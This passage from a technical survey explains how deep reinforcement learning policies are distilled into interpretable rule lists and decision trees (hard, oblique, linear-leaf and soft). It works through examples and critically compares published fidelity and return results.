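A later method, from *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016), is closer to a surrogate. It handles several stages of treatment and begins with a flexible statistical model that estimates action values. It then replaces part of that model's policy with a rule that gives treatment a if a condition holds and otherwise follows the model. The method chooses the rule with the best estimated outcome, with bonuses for covering many patients and using few features. Each further rule replaces part of what remains of the model's policy, until the list covers every patient.

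For each patient, the estimated loss is the value of the model's preferred treatment minus the value of the rule's treatment. Bastani and colleagues define the same loss for VIPER, then replace it with a worst-case weight. The 2016 method therefore partly distils a teacher, and the same steps should work with a deep agent's action values.

### Frequencies attached to textual explanations

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, come closer to rules with probabilities. They generate written answers to questions such as "When will you do this action?", then convert the answers into rules to check them. The method has four steps:

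1. Divide each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", using a small tree that predicts the action from that feature alone.
2. For each action, group similar states and keep the most frequent ones in each group, up to about 70% of it.
3. Turn the feature levels that those states share into a condition.
4. Give the condition a weight for each action, for which the best choice was the share of matching states in which the agent took that action.

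For each action, the rules add up the weights of all matching conditions, then select the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, they use the nearest one. The first step looks at one feature at a time, so it may set a poor threshold for a feature that matters only in combination with another.

In a task where a car must build momentum to leave a valley, rules with five levels per feature matched 92% of the agent's choices and completed some episodes. In cart-pole, rules with two levels matched 73% of choices but earned 17% of the highest return. Terra and colleagues attribute the low return to mistakes in a few critical states. They also tested an agent that tilts mobile phone antennas, and compared their rules with those from an older method, APE.

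| Rules for the antenna agent | Agreement with the agent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, adjusted to reduce conflicts | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Two levels, from APE | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six levels, unadjusted | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| The agent itself | – | 11.08 |

The rules that agreed least with the agent had the return closest to the agent's. The differences in return are small and may be partly due to chance, but they don't support choosing an explanation by its return.

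Across all four tasks, an average of 2.9 conditions appeared under more than one action when each feature had two levels, but only 0.3 did when each had seven. A trained Q-network normally takes the action with the highest value, so most of this overlap probably comes from the coarse levels rather than from randomness in the agents.

### The missing evidence on probabilistic lists

No published study appears to fit a Bayesian or description-length rule list to a deep reinforcement learning policy, although a more thorough search might find one. The agent studies above use CN2, RIPPER, logic programming or weighted conditions, and *ORCAID* gets its rules by merging the leaves of a tree. Any claim about how faithful, long or readable a list from BRL or Classy would be for a deep reinforcement learning agent therefore rests on results from tabular data and on reasoning about what the probabilities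 would mean.

The rest of this section uses that kind of reasoning, applying standard results from information theory and sampling to constructed examples. None of the studies above contains this reasoning.

### What a rule's probability means

If the teacher is deterministic, a rule's probability is just the share of captured states in which the teacher takes that action. If the teacher is stochastic, the probability combines that variation between states with the teacher's own randomness. *Entropy*, written H, separates the two. It measures uncertainty in bits, and is 0 if the action is certain and 1 if two actions are equally likely. For the states that a rule captures,

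H(action, given the rule) = average H(action, given the state) + discarded information.

The first term on the right is the teacher's own average randomness. The second is the *mutual information* between state and action within the rule, which is how much the full state would reveal about the action beyond what the rule does. Three different teachers can produce the same rule, "brake with probability 0.5":

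| Teacher's behaviour in the captured states | Teacher's average entropy | Information discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes in half of them, always coasts in the rest | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Brakes with probability 0.9 in half, 0.1 in the rest | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Brakes with probability 0.5 in all of them | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the top row, the rule omits a distinction that determines the action and may depend on several features jointly. In the bottom row, the rule describes the teacher perfectly. Researchers can help readers tell these cases apart by calculating the teacher's entropy in each state and printing the average next to the rule.

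Adding rules to a list can reduce only the discarded information, because the teacher's randomness doesn't depend on how the list divides the states. In the three-rule braking example from the first section, the teacher is deterministic, so all the remaining entropy is discarded information. The entropy of the action averages 0.68 bits per state with the list, compared with 0.95 bits without any rules. The list agrees with the teacher in 81% of states but removes only 29% of the uncertainty about the teacher's action.

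### Correlated states and narrow intervals

BRL computes its credible intervals as if each state were independent evidence, but consecutive states in an episode are often nearly identical. Suppose a rule captures 100 consecutive states from each of ten episodes, and the teacher brakes in all of them except those from one episode, where it coasts throughout. With one pseudocount per action, the 95% interval for the probability of braking is 0.88 to 0.92 if BRL counts all 1,000 states as separate observations. Counting each episode as one observation gives a fairer interval of 0.59 to 0.98.

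Correlation is usually less extreme. If each episode contributes m states with correlation ρ between their actions, n states are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 states are worth about 92.

Repeated states can also add rules to the list. In the earlier BRL example, recording each of the 20 states twice raises the odds of the two-condition rule from 0.26 to 290, as much as 20 new states would, although it adds no information. Classy has the same problem because its label code uses the same likelihood. A minimum support doesn't prevent this, because 20 captured states can come from a single second of play. Keeping only states that are far apart in time would help. Researchers can also refit the list on random selections of whole episodes to see which rules reappear.

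### Probabilities from weighted data

In the earlier example, VIPER's resampling raised a rule's probability of braking from 5% to 51%. In general, resampling multiplies an action's odds by the ratio of average weights, which was 0.40/0.02, or 20, in that example.

The weights can also make a stochastic teacher look less random than it is. VIPER's substitute weight for such teachers is 0 when two actions are equally likely. Suppose a rule captures equal numbers of two kinds of state, and the teacher brakes with probability 0.5 in the first kind and 0.99 in the second. The teacher brakes 74.5% of the time across these states. But states of the first kind get weight 0, so the resampled data contain only the second kind, and the rule gives braking a probability of 99%.

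Researchers can still use weighted data to choose the conditions and their order, then recalculate each rule's probabilities from an unweighted recording of the teacher. The recording must come from the teacher's own episodes, because states that DAgger or VIPER collected by running the surrogate would change the frequencies again.

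## Hard trees with single-feature splits, oblique splits and linear leaves

In a hard tree, each state follows one path to one leaf, so a reader can trace any decision from top to bottom. The usual hard tree tests one feature at a time and has one fixed action in each leaf, which makes it poor at copying a policy that weighs features against each other. Testing weighted sums of features, or putting formulas in the leaves instead of fixed actions, makes the tree more expressive without making it deeper.

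### How CART grows a surrogate

CART starts with all the recorded states in one node. It tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the split that most reduces *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the teacher's actions are. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, set out the procedure for data from agents. For discrete actions, the usual measure is the Gini impurity,

G = ∑ pₐ(1 − pₐ),

where pₐ is the share of the node's states in which the teacher takes action a. For continuous actions, CART uses the variance instead. The quality of a split is the parent's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their numbers of states. CART then splits each child in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth. Each leaf predicts its most common action or, for continuous actions, the mean.

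On the dry road, where the car brakes if the gap is below the speed, the car brakes in half of the states in the first node, so G = 0.5. The best single-feature split is at a speed of 0.5 or, equally, a gap of 0.5. It leaves 25% braking on one side and 75% on the other, and G is 0.375 on both, so the quality of the split is 0.125. A test on speed − gap would separate the actions completely, with a quality of 0.5, but CART splits on only one feature at a time.

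The next two splits fall at gaps of about 0.32 and 0.68, and the resulting four-leaf tree disagrees with the teacher in 13.4% of states. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce this to 12.5%. CART misses them because it chooses splits that lower impurity, which doesn't always mean fewer mistakes.

A tree grown on actions alone doesn't show how well the agent is doing or where it will go next. Bewley and Lawry's method, TripleTree, chooses splits by a weighted mix of the impurities in the action, the future reward and the change in state. Each leaf also stores the probabilities of moving to the other leaves. In a driving task with two features, the largest trees grown with equal weights on all three impurities had almost the same action error as those grown on actions alone. Equal weighting reduced fidelity most at around 50 to 100 leaves.

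### Constant leaves in continuous control

Leaves with fixed actions suit an agent that chooses between braking and coasting, but many agents choose a force or an angle from a continuous range. If the right force rises in proportion to one feature, a tree with constant leaves has to approximate the slope with steps. With L equally wide leaves, the mean squared error is 1/(12L²) times the square of the force's range, so a root-mean-square error of 1% of the range requires 29 leaves. A single leaf with a linear formula would represent the force exactly.

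Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, show how the steps in a tree's output affect a physical system. Their teacher is a neural network that balances a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. They added random noise to its actions while recording, so the data included recoveries from near falls. They limited the tree to a depth of seven and gave it an extra feature, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. A threshold on this feature acts as an oblique split on angle and angular velocity, which helps the tree distinguish a tilted pole that is falling from one that is swinging back.

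The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the teacher's maximum return of 1,000. But the teacher held the pole nearly still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right. Under the tree's control, the pole settled into a *limit cycle*, a steady swing between two angles. The teacher's force shrinks towards zero near the balance point, but each leaf can only output one fixed force, so one leaf pushes the pole past the threshold and another pushes it back.

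The return doesn't reflect this difference, because the reward is one point for every step the pole stays up. On a real machine, the constant switching would cause wear. The size of the swing is unclear, because Al-Tamari and Kadour report about ±0.5 radians, but an episode counts as a failure beyond about 0.21. They also call the bounded swing mathematical proof of stability, which 50 simulated episodes can't provide.

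### Oblique splits

In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues tested how much shallower trees can be with oblique splits. They fitted trees to trained agents on seven control tasks, using a training loop much like DAgger's. Each round grows ten trees, keeps the one with the highest return so far, and adds 1,000 of the states that tree visited to the training data, labelled with the trained agent's actions. The table shows the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, meaning that its average return over 100 episodes reached a set threshold.

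| Task | State features | Single-feature splits | Oblique splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | 5 | more than 10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | more than 10 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Depth understates the size of oblique trees, since each of their tests contains a weight for every feature. Even so, they often have fewer parameters than single-feature trees. For the pendulum, a full oblique tree of depth 5 has 156 parameters, while a full single-feature tree of depth 7 has 382, counting a feature and a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf. The Lunar Lander tree has 31 parameters, while its teacher has 9,797.

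Oblique splits weren't enough without suitable training data. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained only on the teacher's own episodes, no oblique tree up to depth 10 solved Lunar Lander. The algorithm that grows oblique trees is also sensitive to its random starting point, so they grew ten each time and kept the best.

In six of the seven tasks, an oblique tree earned more than its teacher at some depth. An exact copy would earn the same return, so the two policies must differ. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build momentum to leave a valley, the neural network has patches of odd behaviour in states that the agent never reaches. A tree with one oblique split replaces the network's whole policy with a single line that divides the states into two regions. The tree may describe how the agent drives in practice, but it omits what the network would do in the unvisited states.

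### Leaving the interactions to the splits

The other way to enrich a tree is to put a formula in each leaf, which makes it a *model-based tree*. The formula is usually a weighted sum of features without products, so the splits have to represent any interactions between features.

Suppose the braking agent outputs a force equal to its score, speed − gap + wet × speed. A tree with one split on wetness and two leaves is exact:

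- If the road is dry, the force is speed − gap.
- If the road is wet, the force is 2 × speed − gap.

A reader can find the interaction by comparing the formulas, because the weight of speed changes from 1 to 2 while the weight of gap stays the same. The tree no longer needs a staircase of splits to approximate the diagonal, so its only split corresponds to the interaction.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms that grow such trees:

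- SLIM tries every feature and threshold, fits a formula on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest squared error.
- MOB fits one formula to the whole node and tests whether its weights are stable as each feature changes. It splits on the feature with the strongest evidence of instability, then searches for the best threshold.
- CTree also looks for unstable weights, but with a test for linear association, and it chooses the threshold by a statistical test as well.
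- GUIDE tests whether the signs of the formula's errors depend on one feature or on a pair of features.

SLIM's exhaustive search tends to favour features with many possible thresholds. The other three choose the feature first to avoid this bias.

Herbinger and colleagues generated data from three known functions, trained a statistical model or a set of boosted trees on them, and fitted surrogates to that model's predictions. They repeated this 100 times, using 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases each time. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

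The first function, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, contains a smooth interaction between x₂ and x₃, and all features are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The interaction accounts for 15% of the variance, so a single linear formula without splits would have an R² of 0.85. If L leaves divide the space evenly, the unexplained share falls to 15%/L², which is 3.75% for two leaves and 0.06% for 16. The trees came close to this, with an R² of about 0.963 for two leaves and 0.999 for 16. When imitating the statistical model, all four algorithms needed around 16 leaves to reach 0.999. Fidelity is excellent at that size, but a reader would have to compare 16 formulas to discover the interaction.

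In the second function, the weight of x₂ changes abruptly between −8, 0, 8 and 16, depending on a yes/no feature and on whether x₁ is above its average, so four leaves are enough. SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four in every run when they imitated the boosted trees under one common setting. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ and fit worse despite using many more leaves. On the third function, which combined smooth and abrupt interactions, SLIM and GUIDE did slightly better, but MOB and CTree divided the space more consistently from run to run.

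Model-based trees therefore suit interactions that switch at a threshold. For smooth interactions, Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering models with explicit terms for pairs of features. They also point out that a split doesn't prove an interaction, because a tree with linear leaves also has to split to fit a single feature's curved effect. Their test functions had at most four features and involved no agents, so the results don't show which kind of interaction neural policies contain.

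### ORCAID: oblique splits and linear leaves together

*ORCAID* combines both extensions for agents with continuous actions. The method has seven steps:

1. Run the teacher and group the states it visits into clusters. Sample new states around the cluster centres by adding random noise, and ask the teacher for its action in each. Without the clusters, the states that the teacher visits most often would dominate the fit.
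2. At each node, fit a linear formula for every action dimension. Make the node a leaf if the error is already small, if few states remain, or if the tree has reached its maximum depth.
3. Otherwise, compress the features into fewer dimensions and draw random hyperplanes, each through as many sampled states as there are dimensions (in two dimensions, a line through two states). Fit formulas on both sides of each hyperplane and keep the one with the smallest weighted squared error.
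4. If that error is still too large, refine the split by *differential evolution*, a search that repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.
5. In each leaf, drop features whose weights are tiny or whose removal hardly increases the error.
6. Merge neighbouring leaves if a single formula fits them well enough, and simplify the combined conditions.
7. Run the surrogate, collect the states in which its action is far from the teacher's, and refit with these added. Repeat until the return drops or no such states remain.

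The resulting rules don't overlap, so their order doesn't matter. In Mountain Car, merging reduced a tree of depth 3 to two rules. One applies if any of three oblique conditions holds, and the other applies otherwise. Together they match the teacher's return.

The researchers compared ORCAID with three baselines, CART, Cubist and RuleFit, all trained with the same DAgger-style loop. Cubist produces rules with single-feature conditions and a linear formula for each rule, but needs a separate model for every action dimension. RuleFit takes rules from many trees and adds them as yes/no features to one linear formula for the whole state space. The table shows each surrogate's return as a share of the teacher's, averaged over nine runs, with the surrogate's size in brackets. For ORCAID, size counts the non-zero weights in the conditions and formulas plus each use of a condition in a rule.

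| Task | ORCAID | CART | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
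| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

ORCAID's models are smaller than Cubist's in all nine tasks, and their return is higher in five. But Cubist has a lower error on test data in seven tasks and ties in one, so the results don't support the paper's claim that ORCAID has the best fidelity. In Swimmer, for example, Cubist's mean squared error is 0.036 and ORCAID's is 0.059.

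In Half Cheetah, the largest task, Cubist had a higher return and lower error than ORCAID, with a model more than twice the size. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of seven percentage points in return, since the standard errors are only about two points for ORCAID and one for Cubist, although the paper calls the difference insignificant.

The sizes are also less comparable than they look, because each method is shown at its own best setting. Cubist's size of 2,761 in Swimmer is for a model allowed 110 rules. With ten rules, Cubist had a size of about 200, 95% of the teacher's return and an error of 0.049. An ORCAID model of size 244 did about equally well, with 93% of the return and an error of 0.047. In Pendulum, ORCAID is still better at a similar size, with 92% of the teacher's return at size 120, compared with 86% for Cubist at size 115.

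CART's sizes are inflated because the formula adds one unit for every state feature in every leaf, although a constant leaf holds only one number per action dimension. In Inverted Pendulum, which has four features, a tree with one threshold and two constants counts as size 10. CART's low returns in four of the harder tasks are therefore better evidence against constant leaves than its sizes are.

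Al-Tamari and Kadour also used Inverted Pendulum, a pole-balancing task. In the *ORCAID* experiments, Cubist with a single rule, a linear formula of size 4, reached 101% of the teacher's return. With four rules, its error fell from 0.017 to 0.008, but its return dropped to 82%. A tree may be unnecessary for this task, and fitting the teacher's actions more closely didn't improve balancing.

The researchers also asked six language models to rate the surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions about explainability. In the comparison with CART, ORCAID averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 in seven tasks and CART averaged between 1.6 and 2.8, but ORCAID scored slightly lower in Hopper and Half Cheetah. In the comparison with Cubist, ORCAID scored clearly higher in eight tasks and tied in Hopper. These scores are weak evidence about human readers. Surrogates with few regions or parameters score higher on several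 of the questions, so the ratings partly measure size again, and the prompts always presented ORCAID as "Model A". The researchers list agreement with human judgement as an open question.

The largest task tested with ORCAID had 17 state features and six action dimensions, and the researchers say bigger ones may require selecting features first. ORCAID also assumes a deterministic teacher that it can query freely. For stochastic teachers, the researchers suggest leaves that output a normal distribution around the linear formula, which would restore some of the information about randomness that a probabilistic rule provides.

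### Trees that are optimal for their size

None of these methods guarantees the best tree of a given size. In 2023, Vos and Verwer calculated such trees for problems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. They expressed the choice of tests and leaf actions as a mixed-integer linear program that maximises the return directly. Standard software can prove that a solution to such a program is optimal. VIPER's trees often earned less than optimal trees of the same maximum depth, so they aren't generally the smallest trees for their return. Optimal trees of depth 3 often came close to the best return of any policy.

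Vos and Verwer attribute the gap to imitation, because a small tree can't represent a complicated teacher, and the small tree that copies the teacher most closely isn't necessarily the one with the highest return. When the teacher chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions, as in the grid from Coppens and colleagues, a tree needs extra leaves to copy those choices, which a tree optimised for return doesn't need.

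An optimal tree doesn't explain the network, however, because it is computed without using the network as a teacher. If the two agree, it is because they are similar solutions to the same task.

### Putting a weighted sum into words

A threshold on one feature translates easily into words, such as "the car is fast". Some weighted sums do too. Engelhardt and colleagues' tree for Mountain Car has a single test, which amounts to accelerating right if

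velocity > 0.0042 + 0.0089 × position

and left otherwise. Velocities range up to 0.07 in either direction and the right-hand side stays between about −0.006 and 0.010, so the rule roughly means "push the way the car is already moving".

Their rule for cart-pole is harder to put into words. It chooses the direction of the push by testing whether

4.904 × position − 0.183 × velocity + 19.150 × angle + 1.520 × angular velocity ≤ −0.0003.

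The sum adds metres to radians and has no obvious physical meaning. To find out which terms matter, Engelhardt and colleagues varied each weight from the negative of its value to twice its value and measured the return. The angle mattered most, and they could set the weight of the cart's velocity to zero without lowering the return.

In this rule, the most important feature has the largest weight and the least important has the smallest, but this wasn't true in many other nodes. One reason is that weights depend on units. Measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians would divide its weight by about 57 without changing the rule. Readers therefore can't judge importance from the printed weights alone.

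ORCAID avoids the problem of units by scaling continuous features to between 0 and 1, but its formulas are longer. One of its smallest models for Swimmer, a chain of three links that propels itself through a fluid, has only two regions. The condition that separates them uses a weighted sum of five features, and one of the formulas for the motors' torques contains seven. The researchers interpret the first region as the power stroke, mainly because the second joint's angle and the sideways velocity have the largest weights in the condition. This interpretation is plausible but would need a check like the one for cart-pole.

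The two formulas for the first motor give the second joint's angle a weight of −0.8 in one region and +1 in the other, so its effect on the torque reverses. The boundary between the regions depends on five features, including that angle, so the reversal could reflect an interaction with the other four features, a curved effect of the angle itself, or both. A reader can't tell which from the formulas alone.

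## Soft trees and what is lost in making them hard

Like a strict rule list, a hard tree is difficult to train by gradient descent. A soft tree avoids this problem because its tests give probabilities instead of yes/no answers, so its output changes smoothly with its weights. Gradient descent can then adjust all the tests together, whereas CART picks them one at a time and never revises them. But a state no longer follows a single path, which makes the tree hard to read. Researchers therefore often convert the trained soft tree into a hard one, a step called *discretisation*. The hard tree may act quite differently from the soft one.

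### From mixtures of experts to soft trees

The mixture of experts dates from 1991, and Jordan and Jacobs nested such mixtures into a hierarchy in 1994. *Dropout Regularization in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* points out that if the experts at the leaves are constants, the hierarchy resembles a neural network with one hidden layer, except that the tree ties the hidden units together. İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın later made the shape of the tree learnable too, using greedy growth in 2012 and gradient descent in 2014.

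*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* returns to a fixed shape and constant leaves because the goal is to explain a network. Frosst and Hinton call their model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because each leaf gives the same output whatever the input. Models with more capable experts at the leaves, such as MoËT and SMoSE, are hybrids, which the next section covers.

### How a soft tree computes its output

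In state x, test i takes the right-hand branch with probability

pᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ))),

where wᵢ contains one weight per feature and bᵢ is a constant. The *inverse temperature* β sets how sharp the decision is. The one-test tree for the dry road in the first section brakes with a probability of 62% at a speed of 0.55 and a gap of 0.5. If β is ten times as large, the probability rises to 99.3%. The boundary, where the probability is 50%, stays on the diagonal.

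The *path probability* P of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. Each leaf ℓ also has a learned number φ for every action, which gives the leaf's distribution:

Q_ℓ(a) = e^(φ_ℓa) / ∑ e^(φ_ℓa′), summed over all actions a′.

The tree's averaged output is then ∑ P_ℓ(x) × Q_ℓ(a) over all leaves. Suppose that a tree of depth two for the car has these values in some state:

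| Path | Path probability | Leaf's probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Right, left | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Left, right | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Left, left | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.1 |

The most likely path has a probability of only 0.42, so a reader who follows it alone misses 58% of the weight behind the prediction. That reader would also get the action wrong, because the leaf on that path strongly favours braking. The averaged probability of braking is 0.47, so the tree as a whole slightly favours coasting.

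Frosst and Hinton avoid this mismatch by using the likeliest leaf's distribution as the output. Averaging over the leaves was slightly more accurate in their experiments, but an explanation would then have to include every test in the tree. Even when the output comes from one leaf, the tests on its path don't fully explain why that leaf was chosen. Suppose the first test sends the input right with probability 0.6, and the next test on that side splits 0.55 to 0.45. The two leaves on the right then have path probabilities of 0.33 and 0.27. If the test on the left splits 0.95 to 0.05, one of its leaves has probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and is chosen, although the first test gives the right side a higher probability. A hard tree with the same weights would go right and end at a different leaf.

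Soft trees are also hard to read because they have many parameters. With eight features and four actions, a soft tree of depth four has 199, not counting β. Its 15 tests have nine parameters each (135 in total), and its 16 leaves have four each (64 in total). A hard tree of the same shape with single-feature tests has 46, because each test has only a feature and a threshold, and each leaf has only an action.

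### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

To train the tree, Frosst and Hinton compare each leaf's distribution with the target probabilities T, which can come from the teacher, and weight the mismatch by the leaf's path probability:

loss(x) = ∑ P_ℓ(x) × (−∑ T(a) log Q_ℓ(a)).

This follows the paper's description in words, because the printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The loss falls when a leaf's distribution moves towards the target, or when the tests send the state to a leaf that already fits the target. For fixed leaves, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the best-fitting leaf, so training itself favours fairly hard decisions.

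But learning stops if decisions become hard too early. If a test sends nearly every state the same way, its gradient is close to zero and it gets stuck. Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty for using the two branches unevenly. They halve its strength with each level of depth, noting that it suits deeper tests less well. The penalty may also suit some agents badly, since a test that picks out a rare but dangerous state should use its branches unevenly.

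On a standard set of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 classified 94.45% of test images correctly when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when the targets also included a neural network's probabilities. The network itself scored 99.21%. The gap was wider on a dataset of letters described by simple numerical attributes, where the tree scored 81.0% and its teacher, a group of networks, scored 95.9%. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with the teacher.

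### Soft trees that imitate deep agents

In 2019, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues applied the method to an agent that plays Super Mario and inspected the weights in each test to see which parts of the screen influenced its actions. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) cites this work as a case where the fitted models perform worse than the network, and therefore measures agreement with the teacher as well as return.

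Dahlin and colleagues compared soft and hard trees as imitators of deep Q-networks. In Mountain Car, the network had 1,419 parameters. They recorded 1,500 episodes, balanced the data so that all three actions were equally common, and fitted trees of depth 2 to 9. They measured how often each tree agreed with the network on an even grid of 10,000 states. Agreement kept rising with depth for the hard trees, but for the soft trees it was highest at depth 5 and fell for deeper trees, which appeared to overfit.

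The soft tree of depth 5 had 190 parameters and earned a return close to the network's. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the network. Dahlin and colleagues give the depth-7 tree 330 parameters, counting two per test, but a tree of that depth has at most 127 tests, or 254 parameters, so their figure must include something else.

In cart-pole, the smallest soft tree with a perfect average return had 52 parameters, while the smallest hard tree had six, enough for three single-feature tests. The soft trees failed altogether in a racing game with 96-by-96-pixel images as input. In the same game, hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the network on individual tracks, but every lap began at the same point, so the trees may have partly memorised the track.

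Soft trees had little advantage in these tasks. When a teacher can label states, standard software can fit a hard tree directly. Soft trees are more useful when there is no teacher and the tree has to learn from reward.

### Soft trees trained by reward

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) replace the agent's neural network with a soft tree. They train the tree by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Each test has the score α(β·x − φ), where β now stands for the feature weights, φ is a threshold and α is the steepness of that test.

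They chose policy gradient over Q-learning after studying a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning's update is zero at five thresholds, so training can stall at a bad one. The policy-gradient update is zero at only one threshold, about 2.465. This supports their choice, but the example has only one feature and one test, so it proves little about larger trees.

The method also works for rule lists. In a soft list, each test splits the probability between an immediate outcome and the rest of the list, and each outcome is a distribution over actions. Before discretisation, the list is therefore a probabilistic rule list with soft conditions. Its probabilities are part of the agent's own policy, whereas those in a list fitted by BRL summarise another policy.

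Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues proposed *cascading decision trees* in 2020 to reduce the repetition inside a soft tree. If several tests use the difference between speed and gap, an ordinary soft tree has to learn it separately for each one. In a cascade, a first tree computes a few weighted sums of the features, and a second tree tests only those sums. With eight features, a first tree with one test and two sums in each leaf has 9 + 32 = 41 parameters. A second tree of depth four has 15 tests with three parameters each, which brings the total to 86, compared with 135 for the tests of an ordinary soft tree of the same depth. The reader also has only a few combinations to interpret, although they may differ between the leaves of the first tree.

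### Discretisation step by step

Silva and colleagues turn a trained soft tree into a hard tree with single-feature tests as follows:

1. In each test, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the threshold φ by that weight, so that it applies to the raw feature.
3. Replace the branch probability with a yes/no answer.
4. In each leaf, keep only the likeliest action.

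The first step should compare the absolute values of the weights, because the most influential weight may be negative. If it is, the second step should reverse the direction of the test. The weights depend on the features' units, so the choice of feature does too.

Suppose a soft test on the dry road favours braking when

speed − 0.95 × gap > 0.025.

This is almost the diagonal, and the car brakes in half of all states. Speed has the larger weight, so discretisation drops the gap and divides the threshold, 0.025, by speed's weight, 1. The new test is speed > 0.025, so the car brakes in nearly all states. This test agrees with the soft test in 52.5% of states, barely better than chance. A threshold of 0.5 on speed would raise agreement to about 76%. The old threshold was right only when the test included the gap, and the procedure doesn't re-estimate it.

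The action can change even if no weight changes much. For example, a test might use eight features that range evenly from 0 to 1, with one weight of 0.20, seven weights of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.625. The soft test favours "yes" in half of all states. Discretisation moves no weight by more than 0.15, but the dropped features contributed up to 1.05 to the score, and the remaining one contributes at most 0.20. The new threshold is 0.625/0.20, or 3.125, which the feature can never reach, so the result is always "no" and everything on the test's "yes" side is unreachable. Silva and colleagues' full rule list for landing a spacecraft contains many rules that can never apply, though they attribute this to earlier rules in the list.

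Hardening the branches can change the tree's actions even if every weight stays the same. In the depth-two example, the averaged tree favours coasting, but the hard tree takes the more probable branch at each test, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and brakes. A state near the boundary of the first test can end up in a different subtree. One changed action can lead to others, as in behaviour cloning.

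### The measured losses

Silva and colleagues measured average returns before and after discretisation. In the wildfire task, two drones follow spreading fires. In the StarCraft task, three units look for enemies. The last column is for an ordinary hard tree fitted to the recorded choices of each task's best agent.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, discretised | Soft rule list | Same list, discretised | Hard tree fitted to recorded choices |
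|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | −3.0 |

The paper emphasises that discretised trees score up to seven times as high as the fitted hard tree. That ratio comes from cart-pole, where the fitted tree scored only 66.3. Hard trees fitted to better data do far better on this task, as Engelhardt and colleagues showed with single-feature trees.

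Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found a much larger loss in cart-pole. They repeated the comparison with their own soft trees and added hard trees of depth 8 fitted to a neural agent. They also included SYMPOL, their method for training hard trees directly by reward.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, discretised | Hard tree fitted to network | SYMPOL | Neural network |
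|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 | −191 |

Both groups' soft trees had a perfect return in cart-pole, but after discretisation one kept nearly all of it and the other lost three quarters. A soft tree's return therefore doesn't predict how much discretisation will reduce it. In the pendulum task, where actions are continuous, part of the loss is probably because a hard tree with constant leaves can't vary its force smoothly, as a soft tree does by averaging over leaves.

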